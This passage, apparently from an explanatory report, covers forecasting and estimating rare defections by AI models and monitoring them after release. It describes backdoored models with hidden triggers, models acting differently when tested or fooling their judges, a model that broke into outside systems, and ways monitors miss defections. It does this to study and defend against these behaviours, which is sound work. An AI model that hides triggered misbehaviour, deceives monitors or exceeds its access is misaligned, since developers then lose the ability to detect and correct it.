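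A forecast is possible before any defection has occurred because a query's elicitation probability, meaning its chance of producing a defection, carries more information than a single answer. If that chance is 1% for one query and one in a billion for another, a single answer to each will probably contain no defection.

### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for a model that will receive n queries:

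- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one defection if the model answers each query once. It equals 1 − (1 − e(x₁))(1 − e(x₂))…(1 − e(xₙ)).

The risk from the worst single query can differ greatly from the aggregate risk, which is the chance that at least one query produces the misbehaviour. If each of 100,000 queries has a 0.01% chance of producing it, the worst-query risk is 0.01% and no query is above the 50% threshold, but the aggregate risk is 99.995%.

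Worst-query risk, behaviour frequency and aggregate risk all depend mainly on the most dangerous queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues use Q(n) as the forecast of worst-query risk. To forecast behaviour frequency, they find the n at which Q(n) equals the threshold and take 1/n. To forecast aggregate risk, they simulate n queries, using measured probabilities for ordinary queries and forecast probabilities for queries too rare for the test set to contain.

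### From ten scores to a forecast

The method first converts each elicitation probability into a score:

s = −ln(−ln e(x)).

A higher probability gives a higher score. Scores can take any value, positive or negative, so an extrapolated score always converts back into a probability between 0 and 1.

Let S(s) be the share of queries with a score above s. The method assumes that, for high scores, the logarithm of this share follows a straight line:

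ln S(s) = a·s + b,

where a is negative. The assumption comes from *extreme value theory*, the statistics of maxima. For many distributions, the highest of a large number of independent draws approximately follows one of three standard shapes. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of a value above s is

1 − exp(−z), with z = e^(−(s − μ)/β),

where μ and β set the location and spread. When s is large, z is small and 1 − exp(−z) is almost equal to z. The logarithm of z is −(s − μ)/β, which is a straight line in s. The theory doesn't guarantee that a model's scores will have this shape, so the case for it rests largely on experiments.

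With m test queries, the tester assigns the i-th highest score an estimated share of i/(m + 1) and fits the line to the ten highest scores by least squares. One query in n exceeds the score at which S(s) equals 1/n. Setting ln S(s) to −ln n and solving gives

s(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and Q(n) = exp(−e^(−s(n))).

Suppose a developer measures 999 queries to the coding assistant. The highest elicitation probability is 1%, the tenth highest is 0.01%, and the eight scores in between lie exactly on a line. The fit gives a = −3.32 and b = −11.98.

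| Share of queries above this level | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% | Measured (tenth highest) |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.53 | 1% | Measured (highest) |
| 1 in 10,000 | −0.83 | 10% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.14 | 32% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.55 | 56% | Forecast |

If the developer sampled one answer to each of the 999 test queries, there would be about a 98% chance of seeing no defection. Yet the forecast worst-query risk for 100,000 queries is 32%. The line used for that forecast also puts about one query in 540,000 above the 50% threshold and implies an average defection rate of about one in 17,500. The developer should therefore expect about six defections in 100,000 uses, and the aggregate risk (the chance of at least one defection) is 99.7%.

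A forecast based on ten scores is sensitive to each one. If the most dangerous test query had an elicitation probability of 3% instead of 1%, the forecast worst-query risk for 100,000 queries would rise from 32% to 55%.

### How accurate are the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. In most of the experiments, the researchers calculated the probability that the model under test would give one particular harmful sentence, or a key word in it, so they did not need to sample responses. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

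They also tested *misaligned actions*, using multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's weights elsewhere. In one question, a government agency lets the model choose between analysing the agency's existing policies and writing new ones, and writing new ones counts as seeking power. The queries differed in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Claude wrote about 100,000 of these prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine.

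The table compares the method with a simpler baseline, the log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores. Each entry is the typical factor by which a forecast was wrong, calculated from the average error on a logarithmic scale.

| Forecast | Straight line through top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous substances | 47 | 235 |
| Behaviour frequency, dangerous substances | 6 | 4,500 |
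| Aggregate risk, dangerous substances | 19 | 330 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned actions | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned actions | 11 | 12,500 |

For dangerous substances, the straight-line forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual worst-query risk 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. With 900 test queries and 90,000 later ones, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. But the average error was a factor of 47, so some forecasts must have been extremely wrong. If that average covers the same forecasts of which 72% were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been wrong by a typical factor of more than 1,000.

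The errors for misaligned actions are small partly because some test sets already contained a system prompt that made the model choose the misaligned answer, which made those cases easier to forecast. In test sets without such a prompt, the average error in worst-query risk was 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues found that the two methods did about equally well when they combined the answers to ten questions into one measure. They also warn that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

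A more realistic experiment counted sampled answers that contained the key word anywhere. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each of 10,000 queries at least 100 times per substance. The typical forecast of worst-query risk was wrong by a factor of about 1.5, while using the highest probability in the test set as the forecast was wrong by a factor of about three. When no test query had a probability above 50% but a later one did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. This experiment extrapolated to at most 10,000 queries, and the others extrapolated to at most 1,000 times the size of the test set. Forecasting for a service that receives billions of queries would require extrapolating much further.

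Jones and colleagues used the forecasts to divide a red team's computing budget between two models, and did so correctly 63% of the time. The forecasts tended to be slightly too high, more so over longer extrapolations. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains part of this tendency. The share i/(m + 1) is correct on average, but the method uses its logarithm. By Jensen's inequality, the top scores are on average rarer on that scale than the fitted points imply, so the fitted line overstates how quickly risk rises. Even if the true tail were exactly straight, a forecast from ten scores would be noisy.

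The shape of the tail can also make forecasts too low. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven open models on real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecasts were too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecasts were least accurate, the typical forecast was 5 to 246 times too low, depending on the model, with no consistent trend by model size.

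The ten highest scores in a test set of 44 make up almost a quarter of it, so they may not represent the tail at all. But forecasts from larger test sets were also inaccurate. In a related experiment on one of these models, forecasts for ten times as many prompts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000, and much too high with 25,000. A developer therefore can't correct the method with one fixed safety margin.

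### Forecasts without a fitted line

Angell and colleagues forecast the risk from unseen queries without extrapolating the tail. If F(τ) is the share of test queries whose elicitation probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

For example, if 1% of test queries have an elicitation probability above 10%, there is a 63% chance that 100 new queries will include at least one such query.

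An experiment tested this on 7,725 rewrites of 309 harmful requests, using a random 30% to forecast the other 70%. The forecasts matched the results closely at several thresholds. However, each request had 25 rewrites, so a random split would put some wordings of almost every request in both groups. The experiment therefore tested new wordings much more than new requests. The formula also gives a risk of zero for any threshold above the highest probability in the test set, so it cannot forecast a query worse than all those tested.

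Importance sampling and multilevel splitting may help forecasting mainly by providing better inputs. Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed sentence because sampling took a lot of compute, but a model can give the same harmful information in many other words. Importance sampling can estimate the chance of a harmful answer in any wording with less compute, and Parulekar and Liu suggest using multilevel splitting for the same purpose.

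Williams and colleagues avoid extrapolation by counting misbehaviour in replayed conversations. This requires far more data. Even then, they estimate that they could expect to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at a rate of about 0.003% (one in 33,000) or higher.

Another approach forecasts how many answers a model will give to a single prompt, up to and including the first unsafe one. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) calls this number the *time-to-unsafe-sampling*. If answers are independent, the first k are all safe with probability (1 − e(x))ᵏ, where e(x) is the prompt's elicitation probability. If e(x) is one in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that the first 1,053 answers are all safe.

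The elicitation probability of a new prompt is unknown, so Davidov and colleagues train a program to predict a lower bound on it from the prompt. They check the predictions on a separate set of prompts and choose the highest bounds that fail no more than about 10% of the time. To save computing, they sample answers for only a random selection of these prompts and weight the results to compensate. The guarantee holds even if the predictions are poor, though the bounds would then be less informative, and even if earlier answers influence later ones.

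In an experiment, Llama 3.2 1B continued the first halves of 99,442 sentences, and an automated classifier judged whether the continuations were toxic. The calibrated bounds held for close to 90% of new prompts.

The 90% is an average over all prompts, so a tester can't assume it applies to just the prompts that seem safest. It also allows the bound to fail far more often than the coding assistant defects. If one prompt in 10,000 produced a defection every time, the bound could be wrong for all of those prompts and still hold for 99.99% of prompts. The method can help a developer decide which prompts need closer checking or how often to let a user retry, but it can't rule out a rare trigger.

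### Triggers that leave no trace

Suppose the coding assistant is extremely safe on ordinary queries. Among 999 test queries, the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻¹² and the tenth highest is 10⁻¹⁶. If the scores lie on a straight line, the forecast worst-query risk for 100,000 queries is about one in 5.6 million. Now suppose one query in 10,000 contains a trigger that makes the assistant defect every time. There is a 90% chance that the test set contains no trigger. If it contains none, the ten highest scores and the forecast stay the same. After release, about ten of the 100,000 queries would contain the trigger, and the worst-query risk would be 1.

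If the test set does contain the trigger, a single answer reveals the defection and the tester doesn't need a forecast. Extrapolation therefore doesn't reduce the number of queries needed to find this kind of trigger, which is still about 30,000 for a 95% chance of including it.

Schwarzer and Niekum derive the chance that a rare kind of query is missing from the test set but appears among later queries. The formula is the same as the one for the chance that a model passes every test and then defects at least once, except that the share of rare queries replaces the defection rate. They add that no method can forecast failures from common inputs alone if the model's behaviour on those inputs reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones.

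A smooth tail is most likely when many features of a query each make defection slightly more or less likely. Plausible examples are refusals that weaken with certain wordings and system prompts that make a model somewhat more willing to seek power. Some triggers might also raise the risk on similar prompts. If an assistant that defects on payroll prompts is also slightly more likely to defect on prompts about salaries or invoices, those prompts could raise the highest test scores. The forecast could still be too low if the risk jumps sharply at the trigger itself.

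If the model defects at the same rate on every query, the elicitation probabilities have no rising tail, but sampling can make one appear. Suppose every query has an elicitation probability of 0.01% and a tester samples 100 answers to each of 1,000 queries. About ten queries will show one defection each, so their estimated elicitation probability will be 1%, a hundred times the true value. A line through the ten highest estimates would be fitted to sampling noise.

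Srivastava's hash-function rule and a cryptographic trigger leave no smooth tail, because each query either produces a defection every time or never does. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test is also a problem, because its test scores may come from a different tail. If the mix of inputs changes in a known way after release, a tester can compensate by forecasting for W·n queries instead of n, where W is the largest factor by which any input becomes more common. This doesn't help if an input never occurs in tests.

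Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its rare failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a larger deployment set, and train the model to reduce the error in forecasting failures in the second set from the first. In one experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret, and a rare kind of adversarial prompt was usually missing from the test set. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. Correcting the forecast without changing the model reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six.

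The training can also damage the model. In early runs on the toxic prompts, the forecasts became more accurate, but the models Schwarzer and Niekum checked answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version preserved normal replies and reduced the squared error by a factor of about three. Both versions need examples of the rare prompts during training, so neither can help with a trigger that nobody has found.

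## Can the rate be computed from the model's weights?

Tests that don't contain the trigger give no information about it, but the mechanism that responds to it must still be somewhere in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to calculate the defection rate from the weights without finding an input that causes a defection. Its methods can beat sampling on small networks with random weights, but they do not yet work on trained language models.

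### Estimating a catastrophe without finding one

ARC is mainly concerned with the deceptive assistant described at the start, which it expects to cause catastrophes far more often than a benign one. If that assistant revealed its deception on only one in a trillion inputs, a red team would almost certainly never see it fail, but an estimate of its failure rate could still distinguish it from a benign assistant. ARC adds that even an inaccurate estimate would be enough if it showed that the model would deliberately cause a catastrophe under some conditions.

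ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates how such an estimate might work. Suppose a judge flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the structure of the model and its inputs shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Plain sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one catastrophe. Estimating the probability of each of the three conditions separately takes about a million runs per condition, or three million in total.

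Three million runs is a bare minimum, because a million runs have a 37% chance of missing a one-in-a-million condition entirely, and missing any of the three conditions would make the estimate zero. With 100 million runs for each condition, the relative error would be about 17%. Plain sampling would need about 100 billion times as many runs for the same precision.

The estimate also depends heavily on the conditions being independent. Suppose that whenever the first condition held, each of the others had a 1% chance of holding too. The true probability would then be 10⁻¹⁰, which is 100 million times the estimate, and three million runs would probably not reveal the connection. The evidence for independence has to come from understanding the model and its inputs. ARC imagines a formal explanation that a program would use to calculate the estimate, without people having to understand the model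 and its inputs themselves. The explanation might be as large as the network and just as hard to read.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that a suitable calculation can estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as sampling can with the same amount of computation. The formula uses these quantities:

- M is the network's output, including the judge's verdict. It depends on the weights θ, a context c and a random input x.
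- π is an explanation of the network's structure, no longer than the weights themselves, up to a constant factor.
- G is the estimate.
- ε sets the precision, so that sampling would use 1/ε² runs.

The principle states that for every kind of network there is a method of calculating G, and for every set of weights an explanation π, such that

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))].

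The left side is the average squared error of the estimate, and the right side is that of sampling with 1/ε² runs. The calculation may take about as long as those runs would. The context is included because, if the network had only one average output, the explanation could simply contain that number. Contexts are drawn at random after the explanation is complete, so it has to describe something more general about the network.

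Matching the accuracy of sampling is a weak standard for rare events. If a defection has probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), so sampling with N runs has an average squared error of p(1 − p)/N. An estimate of zero has a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever p is below about 1/N. For the coding assistant that defects once in 10,000 uses, a method that always returned zero would satisfy the inequality at N = 1,000. A useful method has to do much better than the principle requires. ARC expects this for trained networks because they have a lot of structure that an explanation can use, but this is a further hope that does not follow from the inequality.

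ARC also requires the calculation to be *mechanistic*, a word it has not formally defined. Roughly, the estimate must follow from how the network works, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a program has about a million possible inputs, and a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average output of zero. Someone then runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1, but a mechanistic estimate would be about 100 in a million, or 0.0001, because the runs have determined only those 100 outputs. If the program does always return 1, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, and the estimate should change only once that explanation is available.

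This strictness would be unreasonable in most of statistics, where 100 identical results from a random sample are strong evidence. It makes more sense for a model that might behave well only when tested. A researcher at ARC extends the rule to the parts of a network, since two neurons whose activations rise and fall together on 100 samples may not do so on others. The rule still allows random choices, such as which inputs to check, as long as the results are not treated as representative of the rest.

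### How a distribution passes through the layers

ARC's main method follows a distribution of inputs through the network at once. It applies to *multilayer perceptrons*, simple networks in which each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes each sum through an activation function. The usual function here is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

The inputs start as independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. For a weighted sum, the new means and covariances follow exactly from the old ones. If μ is the list of means, Σ the table of covariances and W the layer's weights, they become

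Wμ and WΣWᵀ.

ReLU is harder because its output no longer follows a bell curve. The simplest method calculates the mean and variance of that output, approximates the covariances between neurons, and then treats the result as a bell curve again. Repeating both steps for each layer gives an estimate of the average output without running the network on any inputs.

For example, take two independent neurons whose sums have mean 0 and variance 1. After ReLU, each has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. If a neuron in the next layer adds them together, the total has mean 0.80 and variance 0.68, and both values are exact apart from rounding. But a bell curve with this mean and variance gives a 0.4% chance that the total exceeds 3, while the true chance is 1.8%. The bell curve gives too low a figure because it is symmetrical, whereas ReLU cuts off only the negative side and leaves a longer tail on the positive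 side.

*Cumulant propagation* corrects for such differences. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a bell curve, including lopsidedness and interactions among three or more neurons. Tracking more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate, at least in wide networks, but the number of neuron combinations to track grows very quickly.

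### Results on random networks

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues analysed this method for networks whose weights are independent random numbers. For a fixed number of layers, they proved that their best version can reach a squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε², where n is the number of neurons in each layer. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions and sufficiently small errors. It guarantees an advantage only for sufficiently wide networks, so they also tested the method on ReLU networks with up to 256 neurons per layer.

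In networks with four hidden layers (those between input and output), the method beat sampling over a ten-million-fold range of computation. In some cases it achieved the same squared error with less than a hundredth of the computation. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a thousandfold. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer than sampling to run, because nobody has seriously optimised the code for hardware.

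The test most relevant to rare defections replaced the final activation function with a threshold, so that the network returned 1 if a sum exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. Wu and colleagues gave their method about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary runs. For probabilities of about one in 570,000, its relative error was under 30%. Plain sampling would need about six million runs to do as well. The method also beat every alternative they tried until the probability fell to nearly one in 57 million.

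This is much better than ARC's earlier results on language models, where its methods had not beaten importance sampling. But the rare event was an easy kind to estimate. It occurred when a sum that varies on every input was unusually large, so the sum's ordinary spread contained information about its tail. Ordinary variation may not contain such information about a trigger that switches on a separate mechanism, which is also a concern for Wu and Hilton's extrapolation from activations.

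Unlike sampling error, the method's error also grows with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the output's variance, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width and K is the highest order of cumulant tracked. At width 256 and K = 3, going from four layers to 32 would raise this bound 512-fold.

### The estimation contest

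In May 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a competition to find better methods for estimating the average output of each final neuron in random networks. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling altogether. Because the task was to estimate averages, the contest did not directly test rare events.

The first phase, which used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, did not support this expectation. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's review of the published entries, found that the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32. The fourth-order method ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes. The review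 is incomplete because the entrants with the highest scores had not published their methods.

For the second phase, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep, partly to make cumulant methods more competitive. This lowered L/n to 1/64, the same as in the four-layer networks where ARC's method had done well. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an entry from August that gave 75% of the weight to a propagation estimate and 25% to sampling. On 100 public test networks, the entry scored about 25% better than its baseline. Some first-phase entrants had also combined the two approaches, using propagation to reduce the random error of sampling.

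Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and AIcrowd planned a report on the results and a workshop in December. A win for sampling would show that it remains hard to beat even when the weights are random and the input distribution is known exactly. It would not disprove the matching sampling principle, since a better calculation could still exist. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* provide a separate award for the entry that most improves understanding, and favour mechanistic methods over ones that rely heavily on sampling.

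### From random to trained networks

Random networks are a natural starting point because every network has random weights before training. They are also unusually easy to analyse, because their activations stay close to bell curves and the low-order cumulants capture most of the deviation from them. But training can make a few high-order interactions important. For instance, defection might depend on one combination of ten neurons in a layer of 256. There are about 3 × 10¹⁷ such combinations, too many for any method to track, so a method would have to identify the one that mattered.

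ARC hopes to get this information by monitoring the model's training. A second program would record each new piece of structure as it forms and add it to the explanation π. ARC conjectures that this would take at most about as long as the training itself, so the total computing time would roughly double. In 2025 it reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks much simpler than a language model, which have one very wide hidden layer and in which training changes only the second set of weights. The same ARC researcher wrote in 2026 that the group did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

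Watching training may be necessary as well as convenient. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing beyond its outputs. If someone scrambled a model's weights this way, analysing the finished model would be no better than querying it. The approach would therefore offer little protection to a customer who received a model from a dishonest supplier. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that cryptographic triggers can stay hidden in that case. The approach better suits a developer who trains the model and can record the whole process.

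A developer could also use the estimate to train the model to fail less often, even if the failure has never occurred. Ordinary training can correct a failure only if an example of it turns up. As a first demonstration, Wu and colleagues trained a network with eight neurons per layer to imitate a random network with 16, using calculated estimates instead of samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. On a large model, training might also exploit errors in the estimator, lowering the estimated probability of failure without lowering the true one.

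### Which inputs does the estimate cover?

A calculated rate, like a measured one, applies only to a particular distribution of inputs. The proofs and experiments so far use random numbers drawn from a bell curve, which don't resemble the prompts users send. ARC's first answer is to use a generative model to turn random numbers into realistic inputs. ARC could then apply its theory to the generator and the model under test as one large network. The estimate would still leave out any kind of input the generator never produces.

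Its other answer is to learn about the inputs from real examples while analysing the model mechanistically. The ARC researcher argues that this is reasonable because training may have shaped a model to fool its testers, whereas nothing has shaped the world's data to do so. This seems right for inputs from most users, but not for those from a saboteur who knows the trigger and sends it on purpose.

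Even with honest users, correlations between rare features can be hard to measure. Suppose the coding assistant defects only when a prompt mentions payroll, asks for a network connection and concerns an old version of the software, and each feature appears in one prompt in 1,000. If the features are independent, the assistant defects once in a billion prompts. If some company's payroll system always produces all three together, the rate could be as high as one in 1,000. A developer may learn from the weights that the combination is dangerous without learning how often users will send it. The developer might be able to count such prompts in past records without running the model, if the explanation describes the features in a way a program can search for.

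A more basic objection is that the tester must fix the distribution before estimating the rate, but a model may respond to something that appears only after release. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If the chosen distribution contains no sign of that year, even a perfect estimate would be zero.

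ARC replies that testers should vary the distribution rather than fix one. A red team would search for distributions on which the estimated chance of catastrophe is high, and the developer would train the model to lower it. Finding such a distribution is easier than finding a catastrophic input, because the distribution only has to give the trigger some small probability. A method that could measure extremely low rates would also make it practical to use the very broad distributions that Wu and Hilton suggest. Plain sampling would need about 30 billion clean tests to rule out the earlier example's rate of one in 10 billion, but a good calculation might need far less computation.

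The reply is weaker for secret triggers. ARC considers a model that acts catastrophically when it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Any distribution that testers could sample from would give the correct factors a negligible probability. ARC therefore wants the red team to be able to describe distributions that nobody can feasibly sample from, such as "the factors of this number". It has not shown how to calculate a model's behaviour on such a distribution. ARC also concedes that its estimator cannot be accurate for every context, which is why the principle requires accuracy only on average over random contexts.

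### Which outputs does the judge flag?

Even a perfect calculation would give only the probability that the judge flags an output. ARC assumes a judge with a reasonable chance of catching any catastrophe, but says it does not know how to build one. A model more capable than the judge might produce harmful outputs that look safe. ARC hopes that even a model skilled at deceiving the judge would occasionally fail, perhaps once in a trillion attempts, and that a good estimator could detect this probability. But training the model to reduce the estimate could make it better at deceiving the judge rather than safer.

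ARC's proposed remedy is to check whether an output looks safe for the usual reason. If the judge normally approves code because it contains no security hole, an approval for any other reason would be a warning. ARC calls this *mechanistic anomaly detection*, but the researcher who described the programme in 2026 could not explain how it would work, and ARC had mostly set it aside.

The judge also makes the calculation larger, because the estimator has to analyse the judge and the model together. ARC suggests that a judge might be a team of language models that investigates each output carefully, which could be far more complex than the model it checks. The behaviour of an agent that searches the web or runs other programs also depends on what those tools return, so the weights alone do not determine its defection rate.

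## What does monitoring after release add?

After release, a developer can have people or other models review a sample of the model's real uses. This sample comes from the deployment distribution, so the developer does not have to guess which inputs users will send, and a trigger that nobody thought to test will appear at its true frequency. Replayed conversations come close, but they contain nothing new since release. Review can also continue for as long as people use the model. Its main drawback is that it usually finds defections only after they have happened.

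AI companies usually use *offline monitoring* internally. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how a separate model, called a monitor, reads transcripts of an agent's actions and flags suspicious ones for people to examine.

### How many defections come before a detection?

Let a be the fraction of uses that the developer reviews, chosen at random, and s the share of defections that the judge catches among them. Each defection then leads to a detection with probability a·s, so the chance that at least one of the first k defections does so is

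1 − (1 − as)ᵏ.

On average, the first detection comes at defection number 1/(as). The table shows this for the coding assistant that defects once in 10,000 uses, with a judge that catches 90% of defections. In 2026, Anthropic used the table's five review rates for different parts of its internal traffic.

| Share of uses reviewed | Average defections up to the first detection | Average uses by then | Chance of a detection within 100 defections |
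|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1 | 11,000 | over 99.99% |
| 25% | 4.4 | 44,000 | over 99.99% |
| 5% | 22 | 222,000 | 99% |
| 0.2% | 556 | 5.6 million | 16% |
| 0.02% | 5,556 | 56 million | 1.8% |

The average number of defections that occur before monitoring detects one does not depend on the defection rate. If the assistant defected once in a million uses, reviewing 5% of uses would catch a defection after an average of 22 million uses, by which time about 22 defections would have occurred. Before release, by contrast, ruling out a rate one-tenth as high takes ten times as many tests.

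The defection rate matters again when review is delayed. If customers use the assistant 100,000 times a day and the review runs a week behind, then by the time the judge catches a defection, another 70 will have followed it. The delay can be much longer than a week. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered that one of its models had broken into outside systems during a test in January.

The formula also assumes that the judge's misses are independent. A judge might catch 90% of defections on average by catching every defection of most kinds and none of one kind. A model that defected only in the way the judge misses would escape detection at any review rate. Never reviewing some customers' traffic has the same effect. A developer who reviews every use by a quarter of customers has an overall review rate of 25%, but will never see a trigger that occurs only among the other customers.

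Sampling works better than the table suggests for agents that take many actions in one session. One of Anthropic's monitors reads a quarter of the steps in which an agent acts, each with the transcript leading up to it. If the agent defects in one such step and nine more follow, the monitor has a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of reading a transcript that includes the defection.

### Why most flags are false

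When defections are very rare, even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false flags than real ones. If f is the chance that the judge flags a harmless use, the share of flags that are real is

p·s / [p·s + (1 − p)·f].

Suppose a model defects once in 100,000 uses, and the judge catches 90% of defections and wrongly flags one harmless use in 1,000. A million uses would include about ten defections. The judge would flag about nine of them and about 1,000 harmless uses, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. For the coding assistant, which defects ten times as often, about 8% of flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct at the lower defection rate, the judge would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless use in 111,000.

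Existing monitors flag much more than that. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested ways to catch agents that falsely claim to have finished a task. When a simple text classifier flagged the most suspicious 10% of sessions, it caught 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% for the best language-model judge. Half of the classifier's flags were correct, because about 7% of the sessions contained a false claim. If a behaviour occurred once in 10,000 sessions and the error rates were the same, only about one flag in 750 would be correct.

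Anthropic's monitors flagged between 0.3% and 1.2% of its internal traffic. At a flag rate of 1% and a defection rate of one in 100,000, at most one flag in 1,000 could mark a real defection, even if the monitor caught every defection. Anthropic therefore uses a second automated stage, which discards 95% of the flags from one of its monitors. Its researchers then read about 50 sessions a week.

To test the second stage, Anthropic inserted five transcripts of staged misbehaviour into a day's traffic, and it forwarded four of them. If it did equally well in the earlier example, it would leave about seven real flags and 50 false ones, raising the share of flags that are real from 0.9% to about 13%. But four out of five is compatible with a true detection rate from 28% to over 99%.

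Knowing where flagged transcripts came from can help as much as having a better model to judge them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a search for misuse by people, not defection by a model. Claude Sonnet 5 checked every message the contractors sent over eleven months and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety tests, so origin alone explained 95% of the flags. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse. How much misuse this rules out depends on how often Sonnet 5 would have missed it.

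Reviewers can also dismiss correct flags. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its reviewers sometimes mistook correct flags for false alarms, which left faulty tasks in a model's training longer than necessary. Those flags concerned training tasks, but reviewers could easily make the same mistake with a monitor whose flags are wrong 99 times out of 100.

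### When should the developer raise the alarm?

If a developer can tolerate some defections, a single confirmed case is not enough reason to withdraw the model. Many factories make a similar decision about incoming goods by *acceptance sampling*, in which an inspector checks n items from a batch and accepts the batch if no more than c are defective. For a deployed model, a batch could be one week's uses, and accepting it would mean leaving the model in service.

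Suppose the developer can tolerate one defection in 100,000 uses but not one in 10,000. If the developer reviews 30,000 uses and accepts the model only if none is a defection, a model that defects once in 10,000 uses has a 5% chance of passing, but one that defects once in 100,000 has a 26% chance of failing. If the developer instead reviews 63,000 uses and allows up to two defections, the worse model still has a 5% chance of passing, but the tolerable model's chance of failing falls to 2.6%. These figures assume that someone checks each flagged use.

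Williams and colleagues used a similar rule to look for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 samples from the second and third weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.4. They assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds. To keep the total chance of a miss below 5%, they allowed a 0.5% chance of missing each kind. A kind that appears 20 times on average has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, so their detection limit was about 0.003% (20 in 700,000).

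The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour. If a single appearance had been enough to detect a new kind, and only one new kind had been possible, the same sample would have ruled out rates above about one in 234,000. Requiring more than one appearance was sensible, because the main evidence that the audit worked was that it retrospectively discovered calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

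Repeating an acceptance test every week brings back the problem of multiple checks. With a 2.6% chance of a false alarm each week, a tolerable model has about a 75% chance of failing at least once in a year. A *sequential test* avoids this by keeping a running likelihood ratio of the intolerable rate to the tolerable one. The ratio starts at 1. Each defection in the reviewed sample multiplies it by 10, and each clean use by about 0.99991. The developer raises the alarm if the ratio reaches 20.

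If the model misbehaves at the tolerable rate, the expected value of this ratio stays at 1 however long the review continues. By Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to a whole sequence of checks, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, even if the developer looks at the results after every use. If the rate is one in 10,000, the alarm comes after an average of 21,000 to 38,000 reviewed uses, far fewer than the generic confidence sequences require.

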